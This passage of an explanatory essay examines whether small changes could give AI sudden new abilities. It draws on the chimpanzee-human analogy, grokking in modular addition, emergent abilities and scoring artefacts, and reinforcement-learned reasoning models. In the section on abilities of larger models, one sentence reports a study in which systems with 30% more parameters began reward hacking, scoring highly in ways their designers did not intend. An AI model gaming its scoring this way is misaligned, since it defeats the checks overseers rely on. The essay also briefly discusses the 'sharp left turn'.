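In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, divides Christiano's reply into two questions. The first is whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. Ngo puts the probability of a yes at about 50% for the first and about 30% for the second. Christiano's reply seems to need both, and if the two are independent, the chance of both is only about 15%. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress, because he thought the whole argument was speculative and left out most of what matters.

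On the first question, some series of changes to an ape's brain must have worked, because people exist. What matters is whether selection for culture would have produced it steadily from an early stage. Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability that this is the main reason |
|---|---|
| It is not very useful without human-level general and social skills | 40% |
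| It would be useful, but natural selection does not directly favour it | 45% |
| It is too complex to acquire without those other skills | 15% |

Only the second explanation supports Christiano. The other two, which add up to 55%, suggest that culture becomes much more valuable or much easier to acquire once other skills are good enough. AI might then improve quickly at some point even if developers had wanted the new ability all along. For instance, if each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through twenty. That doubling involves no threshold, but it could tip a society from losing skills to accumulating them.

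Ngo still thinks the second explanation is the most likely of the three. He can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills, though nobody will run the experiment. He also raises an objection to this explanation. Many animals have evolved to help one another despite similar obstacles, often by starting with their relatives, and language could have begun the same way.

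Ngo's doubts about the second question rest partly on the history of AI. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* set out the limits of simple ones. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted that it could transform the prospects of chimpanzees. Developers at least have humans as an example, but he thinks they understand too little about human intelligence to know which features to copy.

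Designers who want a useful system may also be unable to train for usefulness directly. Training rewards what they can measure, such as correct answers to test questions, and the ability they want may improve only as a side effect. Selection for one ability would then produce another, as it did in apes. Ngo adds that an idea may have a larger effect when more computing power is available, so an idea overlooked for ten years could produce a large step instead of a small one.

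Ngo expects Christiano to reply that sharp jumps are rare in other technologies, even in fields that overlooked important ideas. He thinks AI may be different, because training determines most of what is inside a neural network and its designers contribute only at a high level. But he gives a good reason to expect smooth progress in economic value. People can do the parts of a job that an AI system does badly, so an incomplete system is still useful, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself.

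### A library from the start

Supporters of the cultural explanation of human intelligence object to the earlier step 3. They think the small change to the brain made people better at learning from one another, but that its vast effect also required knowledge built up over thousands of generations. If so, premise 2 compares a civilisation with an ape. Their evidence includes the finding by Herrmann and colleagues that toddlers did much better than apes on social tasks but not on physical ones.

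If the cultural-learning account of human intelligence is right, early humans made a gain that language models cannot repeat. Apes had no culture worth learning from, so they had little reason to become good at learning from it, and since they were bad at it, no culture built up. Language models never had this problem, because pretraining gives them an enormous amount of human writing and rewards them from the start for learning to use it.

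Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this point. They write that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. A participant in the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that passing on knowledge is close to a yes-or-no difference between humans and chimpanzees, but a future AI system would only be better at it than humans, which might matter much less.

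The best answer is that a system can have a library without being able to use it. A three-year-old who lives among medical textbooks knows no medicine. Similarly, a language model might have absorbed every textbook but be poor at combining or building on what it absorbed. A modest improvement in that skill could then have a larger effect than it had on early humans, who had to write the library first. The sign of this would be a jump in ability across many unrelated subjects without new training data. Steady improvement, concentrated in subjects where developers had added data or practice, would support the cultural explanation.

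### What each generation loses

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes furthest in rejecting the analogy. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in an AI system's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with. Pope argues that animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die, and only genetic changes carry over to the next generation. Human culture changed this by letting each generation pass on part of what it had learned.

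He assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection takes a single step. If only one in 10,000 of those leaves something in the culture, about 120,000 remain, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution. The fraction is a guess, and an adjustment in one brain may not contribute as much as a generation of selection. But even if the fraction were one in 100 million, culture would still advance about 12 times faster.

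Pope expects nothing like this to happen in AI. Developers don't train millions of models, discard them all and then make one slight change to the design. They do train each new model largely from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of everything that went into them would add very little.

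He concludes from this that if people understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, then human evolution is no evidence at all about how fast AI will progress. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Its record is no evidence about whether other companies' cars will explode.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the causes of any well-understood event differ in some way from those of the next. Pope replies that we can learn nothing about one case from another with completely different causes, however similar they look. He is right, but his conclusion still depends on both of his conditions, and neither is well established.

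The first condition is that people understand the human jump. Many animals learn by watching others, and some chimpanzees in the puzzle-box study learned the early stages that way. Some knowledge could therefore be passed on long before humans existed, and the decisive change may have been in what people could express or understand. The second condition is that AI has no similar bottleneck. Yet a language model normally loses what it learns in a conversation once the conversation ends. This is the same kind of loss that animals face, though much less severe because the model keeps everything from pretraining. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest continuous learning as one of the missing pieces.

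Pope thinks very fast progress could come from AI systems that help with AI research, with progress speeding up sharply once they contribute more than people do. It could also come from systems that collect their own training data, for example by running a rapid series of biology experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, and its gains to stay closer to the subjects the new data covers. Yudkowsky and Soares also take seriously the possibility that AI systems will build better ones, so on this point they and Pope disagree mainly about whether the jump from apes to humans is a reason to expect it.

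### One case, seen from the inside

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the analogy has a sample size of one. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but they do not control the future of leopards the way humans control the future of chimpanzees. Most differences in intelligence between species have had no comparable effect.

The human case is also subject to a selection effect. Only a species with language can ask how language arose, so anyone who asks will find such a jump in their own past, whether it was almost inevitable or a one-in-a-billion accident. This does not cast doubt on the fossils, the size of human brains, or Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that if such a jump can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AI. But they also answer "Probably" when they ask whether AI will in fact cross critical thresholds, and a single case selected in this way is weak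 evidence that such a jump is likely.

Other animals are some evidence that a small change is unlikely to unlock qualitatively new abilities, at least in nature. Elephants, whales, parrots and crows have had tens of millions of years to evolve the same small change, and none has developed anything like human language. Perhaps many small changes are possible but very few would have this effect. If so, AI developers might find one sooner than evolution did because they search deliberately, or they might never try one.

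The human case also does not indicate how quickly AI would change. Astral Codex Ten makes a comparison it calls forced. Animals have been evolving for about 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and humans separated from chimpanzees about seven million years ago, or 1.4% of that time. The same share of AI's seventy-year history is about a year. But the result depends on where the count begins. Starting with the first life, about four billion years ago, gives around six weeks, and starting with the first primates, perhaps 65 million years ago, gives more than seven years.

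### Below human level and above it

Even if all four steps are sound, they establish only a threshold between apes and humans. If AI systems have not crossed it, a small improvement might give them the general ability that people already have. If they have already crossed it by learning from human writing, a further jump would require a second threshold, and the human case contains no example of one. Miles accepts that human intelligence came from a sudden break, but he believes it was the last one. Vinding likewise holds that a step from zero to one cannot happen twice. The chimpanzee analogy supports neither their view nor the opposite one.

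Most of the pieces that Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is missing are things humans already have. Supplying them would let a machine catch up with people, which could be abrupt and extremely important, but would not by itself create a kind of reasoning that people lack. Concluding that AI would develop such reasoning requires a further premise about what a machine would do after catching up.

Yudkowsky argued in his exchange with Christiano that human brains cannot suddenly become a hundred times larger, but the owners of a working machine mind could make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, and some of its thoughts might run 10,000 times faster. Such a mind might well find abilities that no human has. But a hundredfold increase is far larger than the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's, so it would not be an example of a small change having a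 vast effect.

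## Whether abilities appear suddenly in neural networks

Researchers can change a neural network in controlled ways that are impossible with an ape's brain. They can add a layer, train for another thousand rounds, or repeat an experiment and change only the random numbers it starts from. Small networks provide the cleanest evidence on whether a gradual change can produce a sudden ability, because they need little enough computing power that researchers can train them hundreds of times.

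### From memorising to a rule

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described small networks that memorized their training examples. Long afterwards, some went from chance to perfect accuracy on examples outside the training set. The researchers called this "grokking", a science-fiction word for deep understanding. Networks with fewer training examples needed more training before it happened.

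The standard case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, which gives 12,769 possible additions of two numbers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

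The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This passes the test for a qualitatively new ability, at least for that network, because a network that has only memorised 3,830 answers can't work out a new sum, however many times it is run.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the trained network uses. To add 60 and 70, it does roughly this:

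1. It represents each number as a rotation, like the position of a hand on a dial with 113 marks.
2. It combines the two rotations. Turning by 60 marks and then by 70 leaves the hand at mark 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17.
3. For each possible answer, it turns the hand back by that amount and scores how close the hand comes to the top of the dial. The score is the cosine of the remaining angle, which is 1 at the top and lower everywhere else.
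4. It adds up the scores from several dials and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The total score for an answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* is therefore a sum of terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113),

with a different whole number *k* for each dial.

A single dial barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. If adding 1 moves the hand by one mark, the correct answer, 17, scores 1, while 16 and 18 each score 0.998. The network used five dials, on which adding 1 moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks respectively. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 in total, while 16 and 18 each score about −2.

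The researchers checked this by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing the contribution of any of the five dials made its performance much worse. Removing everything else made it better, cutting the loss by 70%. (Loss is a measure of error that falls as a network gives the correct answer a higher probability.)

Researchers have since found similar methods in related networks. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a network that learns modular multiplication turns it into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 6 is 3<sup>3</sup> and 4 is 3<sup>4</sup>, so multiplying them gives 3<sup>7</sup>. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps on this clock, so the answer is 3<sup>1</sup>, or 3. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and a similar use of rotations in a network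 that produces its answers as images. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned modular addition by qualitatively different mechanisms.

### What changed before the score did

Once they knew about the five dials, Nanda and colleagues could look back through the training run and track two quantities. One was how well the network did using only those dials. The other was how well it did on its training sums without them, which shows how much it still relied on memorised answers. They divided the run into three phases:

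| Training rounds | Inside the network | Performance on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually forms | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises sharply |

The sudden improvement came at the end of a long, gradual change. The rotation method was largely in place before the jump, but the memorised answers interfered with it until weight decay removed them. Weight decay is a common training technique that constantly pulls every parameter towards zero. It favours the rotation method, which needs smaller parameters than memorising thousands of answers does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok. When they had enough training examples, they learned the training sums and the unseen ones at the same time.

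So an ability can appear suddenly to someone who watches only the test score, even though the network has been changing steadily for thousands of training rounds. The early signs may not help anyone foresee new abilities, because the researchers found them by working backwards from the method the network eventually learned. They also could not predict when the jump would happen.

Multiplication shows how easy it is to miss such signs. Earlier researchers looked for the simple rotations that addition uses and found a jumble of every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that the jumble came from using the wrong mathematical tool, and that one suited to multiplication reveals a few clean frequencies. Researchers needed a good idea of what to look for before they could see this structure.

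Grokking is also a doubtful example of a modest gain. The network needed about ten times as much training to finish grokking as it took to memorise its examples, and its test score barely improved for most of that time. The effect may also matter less outside artificial tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only with a slightly unusual set-up, and the effect was relatively weak.

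### The same network with different random numbers

Training starts from random parameters and uses the examples in a random order. A number called the seed sets both, so two runs with different seeds can produce different networks even if the design, data and amount of training are identical. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the seed can determine whether a network gains an ability.

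In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size. At many sizes, some networks added the longer numbers well, others failed almost completely, and few were in between.

As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Someone who trained only one network of each size could easily mistake the gradual rise for a threshold. If 30% of networks succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a company that trains one of each has a 42% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. It also has a 12% chance of seeing the reverse, and might conclude that making the network bigger had removed the ability.

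There was also a real threshold at a smaller size. Single-layer networks were perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but they never learned to add longer ones, however wide the researchers made them. The first successes appeared abruptly at three layers, though most networks of that size still failed. Success became usual only at a much larger size.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split with English grammar. To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, a network can move either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Does my unicorn move?" They differ on a sentence like "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", where the second rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn that sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. Networks with three layers mostly got about 70% of sentences like this right, which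 suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. Extra layers made the networks more systematic. Most networks with six layers got 100%, but a few got 0%.

The researchers could not afford to train large language models from scratch many times, so they took a model with half a billion parameters, scrambled its final layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They then tested it on MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects and gives four options per question. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the training data, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while others scored 25%, the score expected from guessing, or higher. A model three times the size reliably scored at least 25% with the same mixture.

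A threefold increase in size made an unreliable ability reliable, but that ability was mainly giving valid answers to multiple-choice questions. A model's score on a law or chemistry exam can jump because the model has learned to answer in the required format. This is a good reason to check what a model has learned before treating a jump in its score as a jump in reasoning.

Small random differences can greatly affect other networks too. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a study in which changing one starting parameter by about a ten-billionth affected the outcome as much as replacing all of them. This is an extreme case for the question of modest gains, since a network can gain or miss an ability without any improvement in its size, data or training. But nobody trains the largest models 80 times, so it is unclear how often their abilities depend on luck.

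### Learning to write "you"

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes in a network that learns from ordinary text. A phase transition is a change like water freezing, where a small drop in temperature reorganises the whole substance. Their model had 3.6 million parameters and learned to write one character at a time from about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. They ran the experiment with five random seeds.

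At first the model produced fragments such as "y" and "yo". Between about rounds 230 and 250, "you" and other short words became much more common. The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the variety of its misspellings peaked and then fell sharply. The loss, the usual measure of progress, fell smoothly throughout, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the change.

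Hong and Hong argue that this was a real reorganisation of the model because several measures changed together. One was how evenly correct words were spread through the text. They divided the model's output into blocks of 21 words, counted the correct words in each block, and divided the variance of these counts by their average. This ratio began near 1 for correct words and fell, while the same ratio for incorrect words began low and rose towards 1. They treat this swap as a sign of the transition.

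Most of the exchange has a simpler explanation. If each word has a probability *p* of being correct, independently of the others, the ratio for correct words is 1 − *p* and the ratio for incorrect words is *p*. As the model improves, *p* rises, so the first ratio falls and the second rises, whether the improvement is sudden or slow. Both measures therefore largely follow from the share of correct words, which makes them weaker evidence than they appear.

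The researchers' test for correct words could also exaggerate the change. They counted a string as correct only if it appeared in the Shakespeare text, so a three-letter word needed three correct letters in a row. A steady improvement in predicting letters would therefore produce a steeper improvement in whole words. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested one design on one text and didn't examine what happened inside the network. Their results are good evidence that loss can hide a rapid change in a model's output, but much weaker evidence of a phase transition.

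### Abilities that only larger models have

The debate about large language models began with comparisons between models of different sizes. These comparisons are observational, because companies usually change the data and the design along with the size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. In the tests they considered first, a model sees a few worked examples before it answers. For these tests they used a more specific definition, quoted by McKenzie, in which an ability is emergent if models perform at random up to some size and much better than random beyond it.

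Three-digit addition is a well-known example. According to Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Another curve in the 2022 paper shows results on a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For instance, a model might have to decide whether "bank" means the same thing in a sentence about a loan as in one about a river. Given a single worked example, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

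These examples involve bigger steps than the word "sudden" suggests. The addition comparison included no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a more than thirteenfold increase in size. PaLM also differed from GPT-3 in its training data and used several times as much computing power. A graph that gives each tenfold increase the same width makes such steps look small.

Nanda and colleagues mention a case with a much smaller step. Alexander Pan and colleagues found, in work published in 2022, that a system with as little as 30% more parameters could start reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The change is sharp, but it doesn't show that the system gained a new kind of reasoning, because a system that finds a loophole in its scoring may only be getting better at a search it could already do.

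### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. If a marker gives credit only when every part of an answer is right, a model can improve for a long time without its score changing much, because mistakes compound as they do on any long task. For an answer with 20 steps, the chances are:

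| Accuracy per step | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When accuracy per step rises from 60% to 80%, the model makes half as many mistakes but still fails the task almost every time. When it rises from 80% to 95%, the model goes from nearly always failing to succeeding about a third of the time. A plot of the left column would show steady progress, while a plot of the right column would show an ability appearing suddenly.

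The addition results show how much difference this can make. If every answer had three digits and a model had the same independent chance of getting each digit right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for whole answers would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% for single digits. Accuracy per digit would then rise by about 19 percentage points for each doubling in size from 6 to 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling from 13 to 175 billion. So accuracy per digit rises no faster in the range where accuracy on whole answers rises fastest. These figures are only a rough guide, because real sums often have four-digit answers and errors in different digits are related, but they show that the jump is compatible with fairly steady progress.

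Word in Context is harder to explain this way, because a yes-or-no answer has only one step. Scoring can still make the change look sharper than it is. If a model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 48% to 52%, its choice changes from wrong to right, but a score based on the probability would hardly change.

According to Hong and Hong, Schaeffer and colleagues replotted earlier results with smoother scores and found mostly smooth improvement, but accepted that some jumps might be real. Zhao and colleagues report that, by Schaeffer and colleagues' count, 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still had those jumps under smoother scoring.

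### Why whole answers still matter

The jump matters even when the score is smooth, because people often need an answer that is entirely correct, such as an invoice with no wrong digits or a proof with no false steps. The right-hand column of the table is often the relevant one for judging what a model can do in practice.

Retrying can make up for low accuracy, but only if someone can recognise the correct answer. At 80% accuracy per step, a 20-step answer is right about once in 87 attempts, which a patient user could manage, but at 60% it is right about once in 27,000.

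The argument about scoring also can't explain all of the controlled experiments, because in some of them the networks really did differ in what they had learned. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis of long addition using a smooth measure, the loss on the hardest part of each answer, and the networks still fell into two groups. They also fell into two groups when measured by loss on the multiple-choice questions, and a statistical test showed that the split was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

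Apparent jumps in large models may have another explanation. Krakauer and colleagues describe work that attributes many supposedly emergent abilities to gradual improvements in the general skills of using examples in a prompt and following instructions. On this view, a larger model may do better at a dozen unrelated tests without suddenly gaining a dozen new abilities, because it has gradually become better at working out what each test requires. That improvement could still be very useful.

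### A threshold in the loss

In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues proposed comparing models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on their tests, whatever their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. The pattern remained when the researchers used smoother scores.

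This is closer to a threshold effect than the size comparisons are, because loss falls gradually during training and a small further fall seems to start the improvement. Loss is logarithmic, so a fall from 2.3 to 2.2 means the probability a model typically gives the correct next token rises from about 10% to 11%. A user would barely notice that difference in ordinary text.

The loss at which an ability appears in finished models may not be the same for every model. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions, the 80 runs formed a single smooth group by general training loss but split into separate groups by ability to answer the questions. Two models can therefore have similar overall loss and different abilities, at least when they are small and only partly retrained. Loss averages over all kinds of text, and one ability may affect too little of that text to change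 the average much.

### The dispute since 2025

Researchers still disagree about what would count as an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the subject, describes emergent abilities as ones that appear abruptly at a certain scale rather than improving gradually. It also covers sudden losses of ability. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, but removing too many can make its performance collapse. Larger models can lose more digits before this happens. A threshold that a model can cross in both directions is easier to study because researchers can degrade one model step by step instead of training many.

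Krakauer and colleagues judge emergence by whether a network has developed a new internal organisation, rather than by whether it changed suddenly. They point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last line, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergent. The new organisation also has to be simpler, so that it explains what the network does without reference to every parameter. Temperature, for example, lets us predict a great deal about a gas without describing any single molecule.

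By this standard, the modular-addition network is a strong candidate. It began by memorising thousands of sums and ended up using five dials, and a formula based on those dials accounts for 95% of the variation in its outputs. The evidence is much less clear for larger and messier systems. For example, researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal picture of the board. Another study concluded that this picture was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

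Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A calculator has impressive capabilities but can't adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem. They reserve "intelligence" for the ability to solve many problems with a few ideas, often by analogy, and argue that language models have not yet shown this. This standard is stricter than the test for a qualitatively new ability, which a model could pass with a clumsy method that doesn't help it understand anything else.

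Havlík takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the abilities of neural networks are emergent by nature and that disputes about scoring and loss thresholds therefore miss the point. No single artificial neuron can recognise a cat, and nobody can predict a network's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons. This seems right, but it applies to almost everything a trained network does. If recognising cats and proving theorems are emergent in the same sense, calling an ability emergent doesn't help us tell a new kind of reasoning from a familiar skill.

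Some recent claims about thresholds rest on very little data. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) tested whether models could combine facts from different parts of a set of documents, such as a relative's name and year of birth. They ran 120 trials on four models and fitted a curve that suggested a threshold at about 50 billion active parameters (the parameters a model uses for each token).

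Steele and Katz's own models were all far below that size. They fitted the curve to three of them, with 8, 12 and 13 billion active parameters, and one result from earlier literature for a model with 70 billion. When several copies of a model worked together, success on the harder questions fell across those three models, from 80% to 53% to 20%, so the apparent rise must have come from the 70-billion model. Steele and Katz call the threshold "highly speculative". Their clearest finding is that a newer model with 8 billion parameters easily beat an older one with 13 billion, so size alone is a poor measure of how close a model is to gaining an ability.

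### Tasks with an answer key

The experiments on small networks make sudden gains in larger systems more plausible. They show that steady training can lead to an abrupt improvement, that chance can decide which networks improve, and that better scoring doesn't always remove the jump. But in every case the researchers already knew what a correct answer looked like. They could mark a sum, check a question's grammar or look up a word in Shakespeare, as most people can.

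Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has a theory of which tasks a language model will master just by getting larger and which require a change in its internal structure. Without such a theory, researchers have to base their tests on abilities they already recognise, which limits what they can learn from the results about reasoning that no human has. An unfamiliar ability might raise a model's scores on those tests, lower them or leave them unchanged.

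Nanda and colleagues' network illustrates the problem. Suppose someone who had never heard of modular arithmetic trained the same network on the same examples, but graded it by ordinary addition. They would mark its answer of 17 for 60 + 70 wrong, although it is correct modulo 113. The two kinds of addition agree only on the 6,441 of 12,769 possible sums that come to less than 113, so a network that had mastered its task would score about 50%.

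## What happened when language models learned to reason at length

From late 2024, developers began to use answer keys for training as well as testing, by applying reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a computer could check. This produced reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The extra stage of training took fairly little compute, but scores in mathematics and programming rose steeply. If a modest gain has already given AI a new kind of reasoning, these models are the most likely example.

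### A reward for right answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known account of the method, *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025. Its engineers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. Developers usually show a model worked solutions first, but DeepSeek skipped that step for the first version, R1-Zero, because its engineers suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

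The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave credit for a correct result in the required format. It ignored the reasoning in between. The training procedure then gave each attempt a score relative to the rest of its group:

(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

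Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. If only one attempt is right, it scores about +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

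R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, with 32 questions in each. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single attempt. When the engineers took the most common of 16 answers, it reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. Its responses also grew much longer. It rechecked earlier steps more often and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for either. At one stage its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

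The accuracy curve has one sharp jump, at round 8,200, when the engineers doubled the 32,768-token limit on each response. The higher limit caused both accuracy and response length to jump. Anyone who saw the curve without knowing about the limit could have mistaken the jump for a new ability.

The extra training was modest by industry standards. DeepSeek later put the cost of the reasoning stage at about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the cost it had reported for the original model. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the original model's pretraining text contained a lot of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may have learned to double-check its work from text by people and other AI systems before the reinforcement learning began.

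### What several hundred attempts reveal

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this kind of training adds abilities or only makes a model more reliable. A single attempt can't distinguish the two. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, someone who watches ten tries will probably conclude that it can't solve it at all. But if the chance of success on each try is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

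1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 500 tries. So the researchers gave the original and trained versions of the same models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

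It seems odd that training could raise one number and lower the other, but this happens if a model becomes much better at some problems and gives up on others. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average, one attempt | 5% | 45% |
| Average, 256 attempts | almost 100% | 61% |

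Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems to check whether the original models had guessed them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 questions they checked. On the AIME, it did so for five of the six. The results for programming were similar, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very hard to guess.

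If this holds for reasoning models in general, they fail the test for a new kind of reasoning, because the original model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. However, extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct one. Without one, a model that is right 78% of the time is useful in a way that a model that is right 0.5% of the time is not, however similar their underlying abilities.

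Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, did expand what a model could solve. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its original version no matter how many attempts each was given, though what it gained was an ability DeepSeek-R1 already had.

### Replies from longer training

In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 rounds on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed to solve however many attempts the researchers allowed. The improvement was largest on tasks the starting model was worst at, and smaller on familiar kinds of mathematics.

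This is evidence against a fixed ceiling, but what the model gained is less clear. A model may fail an unfamiliar puzzle a few hundred times because it misreads what the puzzle requires, and training would correct the misreading without giving the model a new way to reason.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that reliability can amount to a new ability. They trained models only on single operations in four artificial systems, one based on a Rubik's Cube, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. The success rate on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates for its steps. In their five-step example, a model with 30% accuracy per step solves the problem 0.24% of the time, and a model with 70% accuracy solves it 17% of the time. They count the first model as incapable because it would often fail 128 times in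 a row.

That seems too strict a use of "incapable", since 1,000 attempts at a 0.24% success rate would have a 91% chance of including a success. But the argument is stronger for longer chains. With 20 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 1 in 29 billion to about 1 in 1,250. Nobody could afford enough attempts at the first rate, while an ordinary company could at the second if it had a way to check the answers. So both sides can be right, because training may add no step that the original model couldn't take and still bring long problems within reach that the original would never have solved in practice.

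Chaining one operation is probably easier for models than combining different skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but mostly failed problems that required two of them together. Scores stayed near zero on problems that needed a different strategy from the one in training.

Developers can get round the first difficulty by training on combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, then tested the models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% for the same model trained on separate problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills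 might not be enough for the combinations. If so, models won't automatically learn to combine their skills, and developers will often have to train for the combinations they want.

### Two small models and a number game

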